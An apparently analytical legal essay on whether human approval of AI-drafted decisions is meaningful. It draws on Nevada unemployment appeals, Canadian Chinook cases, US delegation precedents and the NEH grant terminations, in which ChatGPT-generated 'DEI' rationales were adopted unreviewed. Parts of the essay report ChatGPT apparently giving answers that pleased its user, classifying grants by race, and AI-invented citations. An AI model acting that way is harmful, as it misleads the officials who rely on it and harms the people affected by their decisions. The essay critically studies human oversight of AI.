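At the hearing, the government's lawyers suggested that not every program would have to cover abstinence or body literacy. Cooper thought this might be sensible, but under *Chenery* he refused to consider it because it came from the lawyers rather than HHS. His ruling is preliminary, and he made it without a full administrative record, after the government had barely defended the policy on its merits. He blocked the new policy but did not restore the canceled grants.

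The case is good evidence for the view that reasons are the proof. Cooper identified serious problems just over five weeks after the complaint, using mainly the agency's own documents and declarations from the other side, and did not have to decide whether anyone had really reviewed all the curricula. However, the false citations were discovered only because somebody looked them up, and they were unusually easy to disprove. If an AI system had cited seven real articles of doubtful relevance, a reader would have needed expertise to notice the problem, and the officials might have paid just as little attention.

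### When the reasons come before the reviewer

Nevada has begun to separate writing the reasons for a ruling from signing them. When a worker appeals an unemployment benefits decision, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and issues a written ruling. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described the state's plan for a Google system that would read the transcript and documents and recommend a ruling, with its own analysis. The referee would sign the recommended ruling or, if they disagreed, revise it, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy.

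By March 2026 the state was preparing to launch the system. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the system could draft a ruling in five minutes and that human review might add 10 to 30 more. Without AI, the work takes between 10 minutes and several hours. In tests, the system sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law or missed information in the documents. The agency's director said it had fixed these problems. The contract requires 90% of the system's rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers. The agency has since rolled out the system, according to *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent.

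When referees wrote their own rulings, a ruling that discussed the testimony was decent evidence that the referee had thought about it. Now the discussion is already written when the referee opens the file. A referee who compares it with the transcript and one who signs it immediately can issue the same document. A court can still use the ruling to check whether the result is justified, but the ruling is no longer much evidence that the referee thought about the testimony.

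Court review of the result may also be weaker than it sounds. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that courts cannot substitute their own judgment for a referee's on questions of fact. If the system misreads a witness and the referee signs, the court may defer to a finding that no person made. The court can ask whether any evidence supports the finding, but some evidence will often support a plausible misreading.

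Lawyers in Australia have debated whether such reasons should count at all. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, Pasquale (2025) argues that in many cases the law should require a human to work out the reasons in response to the arguments people make. He relies on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed bridge to Hindmarsh Island. First Nations women had objected to the bridge because of beliefs they did not want to disclose publicly. The law required the minister to consider people's submissions, but he relied on a summary, which the judges held was not enough. Justice Susan Kiefel explained that a minister who reads only a summary is considering "someone else's view" of the submissions.

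The Australian test is much stricter than Judge Friendly's approach in the vitamin case, where a summary and a talk with staff were sufficient. Under it, a Nevada referee who read only the draft would fail, however good the draft was. But Pasquale admits that it may be very difficult to discover afterward whether an official considered the losing side's arguments or had a machine refute them. He cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who discussed "thoughtfulness audits" and worried about their cost and how anyone would define or verify rubber-stamping.

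### What Canadian courts did with Chinook

Canadian judges have had to apply the reasons-based view to decisions by immigration officers who use a tool called Chinook. It displays application information in a spreadsheet and offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which officers can adapt. Karas and Asadi (2026) explain in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* that the immigration department maintains Chinook does not use AI or recommend decisions. The tool still raises the same question about proof, because officers can refuse applications using reasons they did not write.

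In *Haghshenas* (2023), an Iranian entrepreneur who had been refused a work permit objected that AI had helped make the decision. Justice Henry Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input but thought this made no difference. He said a court had to ask whether the decision was reasonable on the record, and "to hold otherwise would elevate process over substance". *Decisions made by AI* (Falco, 2025) quotes another passage, in which Brown called the use of AI irrelevant because an officer had made the decision.

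This assumes what the applicant was disputing, that the officer had made the decision in more than a formal sense. But Brown had little evidence to consider. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools* notes that nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook works. Tao (2025), in *Fair Process*, adds that it was uncertain whether the officer had used Chinook at all. *Haghshenas* is therefore weak authority for ignoring AI in a case with better evidence.

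Applicants did better when they challenged the reasons. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes on a student's application were largely boilerplate that seemed to come from Chinook. Justice Sébastien Grammond set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical, though he did not object to boilerplate as such. In *Khosravi* (2023), he set aside another refusal because the officer had not properly addressed the applicant's explanation of her study plan. He did so without finding that Chinook had caused the mistake.

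*Mehrara* (2024) took this view furthest. An officer had refused a study permit to an Iranian woman because her plans supposedly made no sense for her career, although she had explained in detail how the course fit her education, work and business plans. Her lawyers wanted the working notes the officer had made in Chinook, but Justice Battista refused. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that he considered an officer's thoughts "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to a court that assesses reasons. He then set the refusal aside because the reasons did not answer her evidence, so she won without learning how the officer had reached the decision.

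Battista did warn that the department's daily deletion of the material generated by Chinook might not be best practice. He thought the duty to justify public power "would be hollow" if nobody had a basic understanding of how officials exercised it. In *Ali*, where the government wanted to remove a man's refugee status, he required more disclosure. The government had matched the man's photograph with that of a Kenyan student and assured the tribunal that it had not used facial recognition. Battista ruled that the man was entitled to know how officials had found and compared the photographs. *Ali* was different because the photographs were the evidence against the man, and he could not test them without knowing where they came from. By the same logic, people should be able to see an AI system's output when an official treats it as evidence.

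Tao, an expert witness in *Mehrara*, objects more generally that only a small share of immigration decisions reaches a final ruling in court, and that judges who begin with the reasons don't ask how the officer produced them. Mehrara could show that her refusal was flawed because it plainly ignored detailed evidence she had submitted. An applicant with less evidence might get a refusal whose reasons seem adequate, from an officer who gave the application no more thought.

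### The reply that anyone's reasons can be checked

Supporters can answer that written reasons never perfectly showed what an official was thinking. Staff drafted the findings that the Secretary of Agriculture signed in the 1930s, and people also write bad reasons. *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) describes a Canadian tribunal that took away a man's refugee status because of a harassment conviction in Hungary. The tribunal quoted a Federal Court ruling to show that the crime was serious enough. In *Horvath*, decided in November 2026, Justice Angus Grant found that the quotation appeared nowhere in the court's decisions, and he sent the case back.

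The invented quotation looked like a typical AI error, but nobody raised AI in the case. The man's lawyer suspected carelessness, and the tribunal's parent body directs its members not to use AI when writing decisions. Grant could deal with the problem without deciding who or what had invented the quotation. Judges' decisions can contain citation errors too. Mach (2026), in *Organization’s audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*, reported that the court's chief justice had promised to review the flagged decisions.

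This is a good reply if the purpose of review is to catch wrong decisions. AI may help with that, since software can check every citation in thousands of rulings, which no court has time to do. But the reply is weak if the law requires a particular person to exercise judgment. Horvath's lawyers showed that the tribunal's reasoning was defective, but a well-reasoned paragraph would not have shown that anyone on the tribunal had considered his case.

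Supporters could recover some of the lost evidence by keeping the AI system's draft with the final version, so a court can see what the approver changed. But US agencies usually leave internal drafts out of the administrative record, and they may argue that an AI draft is just another internal draft. If the approver changed nothing, even a full set of drafts wouldn't show whether they reviewed the AI's draft and found it right or approved it without meaningful review.

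### What reasons expose and what they hide

Reasons and a complete record are useful for exposing errors that a reader can find by comparing documents. These include invented sources, evidence the approver ignored, an obvious alternative nobody discussed, and a justification that appeared only after the lawsuit. Reasons and records work best when the affected person knows the facts and has put them in the file, as Mehrara had.

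Written reasons and a complete record are much worse at revealing that the stated reason was not the real one. The Supreme Court rejected a "contrived" reason in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), but it had evidence from outside the agency's explanation. They also can't show that an approver read a draft before signing it, or that the record includes everything the approver saw. They are no help when the organization doesn't ask for reasons. Home Office officials who use IPIC must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, so they leave the least evidence when they accept, which is where rubber-stamping is most likely.

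## The view that courts must find out who really decided

On this view, when there is cause to doubt the paperwork, a court has to find out who made the decision. If a junior employee writes careful reasons and the official named in the law signs them without considering the case, the signature and the reasons prove nothing, because that official did not make the decision.

Supporters point out that legislatures choose decision-makers deliberately. They may want someone whom the Senate has confirmed, or someone senior enough to restrain eager investigators. If another person decides instead, the people affected lose that protection even when the result is correct. Similarly, even a guilty defendant would have a good complaint if the court clerk had convicted him.

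The legal problem is improper **delegation**. Delegation means handing a decision, or part of it, to someone other than the person the law names. Statutes often permit it, and officials may nearly always take advice. Cases are hard when an official follows advice so routinely that the adviser may really be deciding.

### A panel of one member and two assistants

The National Labor Relations Board oversees the elections in which American workers choose whether to have a union. The Second Circuit's *KFC National Management Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1974) began with an election that a union had won. The company objected that supervisors had favored the union. One of the Board's regional directors investigated without a hearing and found no merit in the objection, so the company asked the Board itself for review. About two weeks later, the company received a brief telegram denying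 review, signed "By direction of the Board". It then received a second telegram denying reconsideration.

The law assigned this decision to a panel of three Board members, at least two of whom had to take part. The company refused to bargain with the union. When that dispute came before the Board, the company argued that the panel had really consisted of one member and two staff assistants. The Board answered that its members had "authorized" the telegrams and that the company had no right to ask anything more. It relied on the 1941 *Morgan* decision, which had protected the Secretary of Agriculture from questions about his reasoning.

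The company then asked the court for all the memos, case summaries and other papers about its request. The court refused but ordered the Board to state when and to what extent each of the three members had taken part. The Board's executive secretary replied in an affidavit that one member had been present and that an assistant had voted on behalf of each of the other two. All three votes were against review.

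The Board's own lawyers provided the remaining facts. The assistants had general authority to vote, and members seldom discussed individual cases with them beforehand. About a day passed between a vote and the release of the decision, but there was no evidence that members normally used that time to check their assistants' votes. Members attended personally to difficult or important cases, but the Board considered this one routine. At oral argument, its lawyer conceded that the Board did not claim to have proof that the two absent members had ever considered the case.

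Judge J. Joseph Smith held the assistants' votes invalid. In 1947 Congress had restricted the Board's use of staff attorneys because it thought members were leaving too much to them. Assistants could still review transcripts and draft opinions for a member, but Smith concluded that Congress would not have let them vote on their own judgment.

He reconciled this with the *Morgan* cases by separating two questions. Courts can rarely ask how officials reached a decision or how heavily they relied on their staff. But "those legally responsible for a decision must in fact make it", and if there is solid initial evidence that they didn't, a court may investigate. The court may not need to ask much. The order in *KFC*, for example, required dates and the extent of each member's participation, but nothing about anyone's reasoning.

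The Board's statement that it had authorized the votes did not repair the defect. The members said only that they had given the assistants permission to vote, which the law did not allow. They never said that they had since looked at the company's request and agreed with the refusal. By the same reasoning, if an AI agent acts without a required approval, a manager cannot fix the problem by citing a general policy that authorized the agent. The manager would have to review the specific action, as the court told the Board members to do with the company's request.

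The Board also relied on the Second Circuit's *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1959), in which assistants had voted too. The Civil Aeronautics Board had to use a 16,000-page record to choose among ten airlines that wanted new routes. An assistant cast one of the four votes for one award, and assistants cast two of the four for another. The court found nothing improper because all the members had first discussed the awards for two days and had then told their assistants how to vote. The votes were also tentative, so the members could still change their minds while the formal opinion was being prepared.

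The airline assistants delivered decisions that their superiors had made, while the NLRB's assistants made the decisions themselves. A record of the votes might look the same in both cases. Smith distinguished the vitamin case similarly, because the FDA's new Commissioner had personally approved the rules, however quickly. Judge Friendly, who had refused to investigate the Commissioner, joined in ordering the NLRB to reveal who had taken part.

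### Approving what the boss would have approved

Five days after *KFC*, the Supreme Court decided two cases about wiretaps. A 1968 statute required federal investigators to get a judge's order before listening to someone's calls, and only the Attorney General or an Assistant Attorney General he had specially designated could authorize the application.

In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), a wiretap application stated that Assistant Attorney General Will Wilson had reviewed and authorized it, but neither Wilson nor Attorney General John Mitchell had considered the request. Mitchell was away, so his executive assistant approved it, having concluded from Mitchell's actions in previous cases that he would approve this one. The assistant had Mitchell's initials put on a memo to Wilson, and somebody in Wilson's office added Wilson's signature to a letter.

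The Supreme Court held that Congress had required the "mature judgment of a particular, responsible Department of Justice official" before anyone asked a judge for a wiretap. The prosecutors could not use evidence from the first wiretap or from an extension that Mitchell had approved himself, because the extension was based on the first wiretap.

The assistant may well have predicted Mitchell's decision correctly. A company could train an AI system on a manager's past decisions and let it approve whatever the manager probably would. Even if the system predicted the manager's decisions correctly 99% of the time, *Giordano* suggests that its approvals would not count where the law requires the manager's own judgment. The manager might have noticed that a case was unusual or started to take a stricter view.

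In *United States v. Chavez*, decided the same day, the Supreme Court considered two wiretaps from a heroin investigation. The papers named Wilson as the approver of both, but he had examined neither file. His deputies had standing permission to sign his name whenever the Attorney General's office had approved a request. Mitchell had personally approved the first wiretap, and his executive assistant had approved the second. The Court excluded the second but allowed the prosecutors to use the first, because an official with the power to approve it had done so and the wrong name was only a reporting error.

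Four of the Supreme Court's nine justices disagreed about the first wiretap. Justice William Douglas wrote that the false identification should have made that evidence unusable as well. The appeals court had worried that if the papers could name the wrong person, a future Attorney General could keep quiet about having approved a wiretap that became embarrassing. That worry is reasonable, because the evidence that Mitchell had approved the first wiretap was his own affidavit, filed after the defendants challenged the wiretap, and the lower courts assumed it was true.

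*Chavez* is therefore no reason to be careless about records. A log of approvals is useful only if people don't share accounts or let assistants click for them. An organization that records the wrong approver may still be able to prove that the right one decided, but it will have to rely on people's memories and honesty.

### Work prepared by outsiders

Agencies also rely on outsiders, some of whom have an interest in the result. The Second Circuit's *Greene County Planning Board v. Federal Power Commission* (1972) concerned a plan by New York's state power authority to build a transmission line about 35 miles long through two rural counties. A new law required the Commission to produce a detailed statement of the line's environmental effects. The Commission had the power authority write the statement, checked that it was in the proper form, and sent it to other agencies for comment.

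The statement began by asserting that the line would have no significant adverse effect on the environment. The court held that the Commission had "abdicated a significant part of its responsibility" by using this statement in place of its own. The court warned that an applicant is likely to base its analysis on self-serving assumptions, and that local opponents may lack the money or expertise to expose them.

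The Commission replied that its staff had done field research and would testify about alternatives. It also planned to issue its own statement with the final decision. The court answered that scattered testimony could not replace one coherent analysis, and that by the time of a final decision people might have stopped thinking seriously about the alternatives. The Commission could keep collecting information from the power authority, but it had to do the analysis itself, early enough for others to challenge it.

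*Greene County* is a useful precedent for an organization that buys an AI system and relies on the vendor's report that it is safe or accurate. The organization can check that the report has all the required headings without judging whether it is right. However, the case depends on a statute that made the agency responsible for writing a statement, and many laws only require an official to approve something.

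The Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) supports the opposite conclusion. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecommunications carriers pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural and low-income customers, among others. Each quarter, a private nonprofit company estimates the fund's costs and adds up the carriers' expected revenues. The FCC uses these figures to set the percentage that carriers must pay, which was 25.2% in early 2022. Consumers' Research challenged this system, arguing that the FCC approved the figures so automatically that it had in effect let a private company set the charge. Its brief called this rubber-stamping.

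Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six justices, rejected the argument. She said it was enough that the company's recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given", so how often the FCC revised the figures did not matter. Kagan also doubted that a low rate of revision proves anything. The FCC might be inattentive, but former commissioners had told the Court that the company discusses its figures with the agency informally before submitting them. There might also be little to dispute, because the FCC's rules leave the company so little discretion.

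This passage gives some support to the view that a recorded approval is enough, but the case was about whether the Constitution allows a private company to advise an agency in this way. It did not involve a statute that requires an official to consider evidence, and nobody had admitted, as the NLRB did, that the officials never looked. The Court described the FCC as reviewing the figures and revising them if needed.

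The Court also emphasized how limited the company's job was. The company could not make policy, it had to ask the FCC when a rule was unclear, and anyone it harmed could ask the FCC to decide the matter afresh. A language model that reads an unclear rule will often choose an interpretation without asking, and the approver may never learn that there was a choice. The comparison with the company works best when an AI system does similarly limited work, such as adding up figures or applying a published formula.

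### A tax letter that nobody had read

An Australian case shows that requiring a human decision can also hurt the person it seems meant to protect. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, which he asked it to waive. The officer handling his request, Ian Celantano, typed some information into a computer template, which produced a letter dated December 8, 2014. The letter stated that the office would accept A$839,115.43 and that this amount included interest.

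Celantano had not read the letter before it went out and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. He had meant only to arrange payment of the tax while he considered the interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed money and paid the full amount on time. In 2016 the tax office waived only a small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already waived nearly all the interest and could not decide again.

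In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt. But two of them held that it was not a decision about the interest, because nobody at the tax office had reached a conclusion on his request. They thought a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains, and the letter was only the outward act.

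Justice Duncan Kerr, dissenting, compared the letter to one that an officer dictates, a typist gets wrong and the officer signs without checking. The tax office couldn't disown that letter, so he saw no reason to let it disown this one. Kerr also thought the majority's definition was becoming outdated, since Australian agencies already used automated systems for many decisions and some statutes treated a computer's output as the agency's own decision. The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair but expected such situations to be rare, which Kerr doubted.

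The High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear an appeal in October 2018. The Tax Institute (2018) complained in a commentary that the debate over what counts as a decision did not help in practice with running a modern tax system. *Deliberation and automation*, a journal article about the case, argues for a more flexible definition of a decision.

Kerr's position seems better for cases like this one. If a decision requires thought, an agency that automates its letters can disown the ones it regrets by pointing to its own failure to review them. The lack of thought in *Pintarich* counted against a taxpayer who had done nothing wrong, whereas the lack of approval in *Giordano* counted against the government, which had broken the rule. A law or policy on human review could avoid this problem by letting only the affected person rely on the lack of review, at least when that person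 had no reason to suspect a mistake.

### A test of real decision-making

These cases support a test with three requirements. The approver must have considered the case or given specific instructions about it, been able to depart from the advice, and kept the final say.

The part about instructions is the hardest to apply to AI. A manager might tell an AI agent to refuse every refund claim that arrives more than 90 days after the purchase. That instruction settles the result, and the agent only compares dates. If the manager tells it to refuse claims that look suspicious, the agent decides which claims those are, much as the NLRB's assistants decided which requests deserved review. Even applying the 90-day rule is not individual review, because the manager has considered the rule but not the customer's circumstances. The *KFC* court suggested that the Board could limit its own review by openly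 adopting general rules. A company can do this too, if no law requires a person to consider each case, but it shouldn't then record each refusal as reviewed by a manager.

An approver can depart from advice only if they have enough information to see when it may be wrong. The Federal Power Commission had full authority to reject the power authority's statement, but checking the statement's form gave it no reason to reject the contents.

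Keeping the final say means that nothing takes effect until the approver acts. Some systems put a recommendation into effect unless a person objects within a certain time. Under the FCC's rules, the charge is treated as approved 14 days after the agency announces it. The Supreme Court accepted this because the FCC had already reviewed the figures and set the charge before the 14 days began. A timer that starts when the AI makes its recommendation would fail the test if nobody looked at the recommendation before time ran out.

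The test is much better at catching an approver who took no part than one who took part carelessly. *Improper Delegation of Decision-Making Responsibility Within the NLRB*, a law review note on *KFC*, describes an easy way around the ruling: a Board member could receive a summary and a recommended vote, then tell an assistant to vote as recommended without reading the summary. A court would have to presume that the member had read the summary, and the member would have given a specific instruction, as in *Eastern Air Lines*, without considering anything.

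### Whether large agencies can work this way

The usual objection is that agency heads have too many cases to decide each one personally. In fiscal year 1972 the NLRB received 41,000 new cases, and its members had to decide more than 2,000. The note quotes *Braniff Airways*, a 1967 case in which an appeals court agreed that the ideal of agency heads personally doing what they purport to do is often "impractical and unworkable".

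The *KFC* court answered that members could still use assistants for summaries, legal memos and draft opinions, so they did not have to do all the work themselves. If considering each request was still too burdensome, they could ask Congress to make the regional directors' decisions final, or to let a single member decide whether the Board should review a case. But the Board could not quietly adopt a different system from the one Congress had enacted.

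According to the note, the extra work would be small, since members only had to attend the vote or tell an assistant how to cast it. This is probably right, but it also shows that the ruling required very little. The ruling also hurt the workers. They had voted for a union, but the court declined to order the company to bargain with it, even while acknowledging that the regional director might well have been right about the election.

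Six months later, the same court was more worried about the Board's workload. In the Second Circuit's *National Labor Relations Board v. Newton-New Haven Company* (1974), a union had won an election by 87 votes to 82, and one Board member and two assistants had again refused review. The court ordered the company to bargain anyway. The company did not complain about the panel until June 1974, a month after *KFC* and after its case before the Board had ended. The court thought reopening such cases would unjustifiably burden the Board, which had had some reason to believe its practice was legal.

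The company's lawyer had worked for the Board for ten years and said the practice greatly surprised him. The court replied that a published article had described it. If an experienced specialist can miss such a practice, someone who loses a benefit has little chance of discovering in time that an AI system made the decision. A duty to object early is fair only if the organization tells people who or what took part in the decision.

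The court's advice to ask Congress still seems right for AI. An organization that can't review every action can ask for a rule that lets it review a sample, and admit that it didn't review the rest. The workload argument is also weaker for AI than it was for the NLRB, because an organization can usually limit how many actions an AI system proposes, while the Board couldn't control how many employers would contest an election.

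## How a court examined grant terminations made with ChatGPT

In *KFC*, the Board's own lawyers admitted that staff assistants had cast the votes. More often, officials who sign a decision insist that they made it. After the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) ended more than 1,400 grants in three days in April 2025, its acting head, Michael McDonald, insisted that he had made the decisions. The people who lost the grants proved otherwise with emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, most of which the government had not handed over at first.

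The NEH is a federal agency that funds work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. The canceled grants were worth more than $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several individual writers sued, and a federal court in New York combined their cases as *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. On May 7, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them without a trial, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

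### How two officials chose the grants

Before the NEH awards a grant, outside experts assess the application, staff make a recommendation, and a council of private citizens advises the chairperson, who decides. Chairs have followed the council's advice more than 90% of the time. McMahon saw nothing wrong with that, because several groups of people who know the subject have studied an application by the time it reaches the chair. The agency almost never canceled a grant it had awarded. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only "a couple" of cases, and in the examples he gave, the recipient had broken the grant's terms.

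In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a label for efforts to include historically excluded groups. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and a few related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. This review did not end any grants.

On March 12, two officials from DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the NEH's leaders. Both were in their twenties and had no experience running grant programs or judging humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot" and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The NEH then sent them the staff's spreadsheet, where they looked at a short description of each project, the size of the grant, and whether any money remained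 unpaid. Cavanaugh testified that they did not read the applications or look at the projects' websites. He thought the descriptions were thorough enough.

Fox then took the grants that NEH staff had marked "not applicable", pasted each description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to "Respond factually in less than 120 characters" and to begin with "Yes." or "No.", followed by a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and the government admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

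This prompt made "Yes" an easy answer. Almost any project about people or their past relates to diversity in some way, and the words "at all" meant that a trivial connection was enough. An answer of 120 characters, or about 20 words, left little room to express doubts or say how strong the connection was. ChatGPT also had only the short description to go on. McMahon suspected that it had worked out what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to please him, but this was speculation and her ruling did not depend on it. More importantly, Fox was using ChatGPT to reopen a question that the agency's staff had already answered.

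One grant was for restoring the oldest surviving building from the Dutch colonial period in Albany, New York. ChatGPT answered that the work "relates to DEI by preserving and celebrating the historic architecture and culture" of that period. Another was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War. ChatGPT classified it as DEI because it "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights".

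The Albany answer is silly, and any careful reader should have rejected it. The Colfax answer describes the film accurately, and Fox later testified that he agreed with it. The problem is that the government then canceled a grant because the film was about Black people. A more accurate AI system would have avoided the Albany mistake but probably repeated the Colfax one.

Fox copied ChatGPT's answers word for word into his lists of grants to cancel, in a column headed "DEI Rationale". McMahon counted 1,057 grants that the government had marked as DEI and ended for that reason. Cavanaugh confirmed that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. A "No" from ChatGPT offered little protection, because DOGE also wanted to cancel grants that the Biden administration had awarded. It ended several hundred that nobody had marked as DEI. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years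 survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein.

### What the agency head did

Congress gave authority over these grants to the NEH's chairperson, a post that requires Senate confirmation. McDonald was filling it temporarily, and the termination letters went out over his name. He testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon concluded that he had decided only to let DOGE use his name. Her main evidence was the following:

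- Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He testified that he did not know, and that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel.
- On April 1 he asked Fox to spare the grants whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox "both rejected" this recommendation.
- In the same email, McDonald told Fox that "it's your decision" whether to stop funding the projects.
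- DOGE staff drafted the letters and sent them from an email account outside the NEH. McDonald did not type the signature "/s/ Michael McDonald" and presumed that someone at DOGE had.

The day before McDonald's email, Fox had written to him, "We're getting pressure from the top". Fox added that DOGE would prefer McDonald to stay on its side and told him to say if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later admitted that the White House had not pressed them and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. The NEH's director of research programs wrote that "this was not an agency decision". When lawyers asked McDonald why DOGE had kept certain grants and canceled similar ones, he did not know.

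Some of these facts are stronger evidence than others. McDonald's ignorance of ChatGPT does not show that someone else decided, because officials often approve work without knowing exactly how their staff prepared it. It does mean that he could not judge how far to trust the rationales. When lawyers showed him the one for a grant to digitize old books with movable flaps, he said that it "mischaracterizes the grant". The typed signature is also weak evidence that someone else decided, because assistants often put their superiors' names on letters. In *Chavez*, the Supreme Court excused a false name on wiretap paperwork because an official with the power to approve the wiretap had done so.

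The rejected request is much stronger evidence because it shows what happened when McDonald and DOGE disagreed. McDonald headed the agency but had to accept the result, as an adviser would. In most disputes about rubber-stamping, the approver never objected, so there is no evidence of whether an objection would have changed the outcome.

The government could reply that McDonald gave in. Agency heads often do things they dislike because the White House wants them done, and they are still responsible for those decisions. McDonald could also have refused to let his name be used. McMahon answered that a refusal would have changed nothing. Fox had told McDonald that "we" would carry out the plans before the end of the week, and she read this to mean that DOGE would go ahead with or without him.

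A higher court could also think that McMahon should have held a trial on whether the decision was McDonald's. A judge may decide a case without a trial only if the parties have no genuine dispute about an important fact, and McDonald had sworn that the decision was his. McMahon held that she did not have to accept this testimony because the documents so clearly contradicted it. That seems right, given what he wrote at the time.

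### How the evidence came out

When McMahon first considered the case, she had no detailed evidence of DOGE's part in the terminations or of its use of ChatGPT. On July 25, 2025, she temporarily blocked the terminations because they probably violated freedom of speech. But she found that the grantees had not yet shown that they were likely to win their claim that DOGE had acted without authority.

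The government then produced 27 documents, all from the NEH, and presented them as the administrative record. They did not show who had selected the grants, how, or what information that person had looked at, and nothing in them revealed the use of keyword searches or AI.

On December 18, 2025, McMahon ruled that this was not the whole record. McDonald had said in sworn statements that DOGE staff helped identify the grants, so the record also had to include their material. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the missing items included a shared spreadsheet that officials at several agencies could edit, and email attachments on which the final approvals were based. Four days later, she overruled the government's objections to depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before any trial.

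The government handed over about 3,700 more documents in January 2026 but withheld 96 as privileged. In February McMahon ordered it to produce those too. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse explains that many of them were messages between non-lawyers coordinating their agencies' work, so they did not count as confidential legal advice. In her final opinion, McMahon wrote that the government had not searched for documents in good faith and that the court had received false assurances that the first record was complete.

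The same judge considered the claim about DOGE's authority twice. She was not persuaded the first time, but the second time she thought the evidence allowed "only one conclusion". The terminations and the statute that set up the NEH had not changed in between. The grantees won on this point because they now had the emails, the spreadsheets and the testimony.

The grantees did not get all the records, because Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had also used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some of their messages were gone. The grantees asked for sanctions. McMahon criticized the government's record-keeping but denied the request, because the grantees had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the lawsuit. If Fox and McDonald had argued about the grants on Signal instead of by email, losing those messages might have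 decided the case.

### The passage on meaningful review

McMahon's most useful passage on human review responds to the government's suggestion that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination in the selection. She compared this argument to the excuse used by the comedian Flip Wilson's character Geraldine Jones, who claimed that the devil made her do it. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. McMahon added that lawyers who file citations invented by AI could also blame ChatGPT, but most apologize and accept their punishment.

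Fox had testified that ChatGPT's answers were only an "intermediary step". This could have been a good defense, since an official who considers an AI answer alongside other information, and then thinks about the case, has made the decision. McMahon rejected it on the facts. She found "not a scintilla of evidence" that Fox or Cavanaugh "undertook any meaningful review of whether that rationale made sense". Neither Fox nor the government could identify a single grant that Fox had decided to keep after reviewing ChatGPT's rationale and disagreeing with it.

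She inferred a lack of review from a lack of disagreement. Justice Kagan had doubted a similar inference in the telecommunications case, where the FCC seldom revised a private company's figures, because the figures might have been right. But many of ChatGPT's rationales were plainly wrong, including one that treated a Dutch colonial house as a DEI project, and a reviewer who accepted them was probably not checking. The government could also have offered a counterexample, since it had the documents and Fox was its own witness.

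The passage is about Fox and Cavanaugh, who could have stopped the terminations but did not question the rationales. McDonald had at least looked at the rationales and questioned some of them, but he had no power to stop the terminations. A company could easily create the same arrangement by having an employee check an AI system's output while leaving managers free to ignore that employee's objections. Its records would then contain evidence of careful checking and of approval by someone with authority, although no single person had done both.

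Better checking would not have made the terminations lawful. When lawyers asked Fox why the Colfax documentary counted as DEI, he answered, "It's focused on a singular race." He would presumably have canceled that grant even after careful review. McMahon relied on Fox's agreement with ChatGPT as a further reason to treat its classifications as the government's own. Meaningful review by Fox might have saved the grant for the house in Albany, but he would still have applied the same DEI criterion.

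### What the court held

McMahon held the terminations unlawful on three grounds:

- **Free speech.** The government violated the First Amendment by ending grants because it thought the projects expressed views associated with DEI, and because it associated the grants with the Biden administration.
- **Equal protection.** It violated the Fifth Amendment by using race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to pick out grants. For example, ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans and "No" for a project in which veterans and, in separate forums, people in West Texas would discuss literature about war.
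- **Lack of authority.** Congress had given DOGE no power to identify, select or direct the termination of NEH grants, and DOGE officials had done all three.

The equal protection ruling has the clearest consequence for other uses of AI. McMahon wrote that AI-generated classifications the government adopts in its official actions are "the Government’s own for constitutional purposes". An agency therefore cannot escape responsibility for discrimination by showing that no official chose the discriminatory reason. She also noted that Fox admitted he had done nothing to keep ChatGPT from discriminating by race.

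The ruling on authority agrees with the test in *KFC*, under which the people legally responsible for a decision must actually make it. It goes further in one respect, because the NLRB's assistants worked for the Board, whereas Congress had never given DOGE any role in these grants and the president's orders described its role as advisory.

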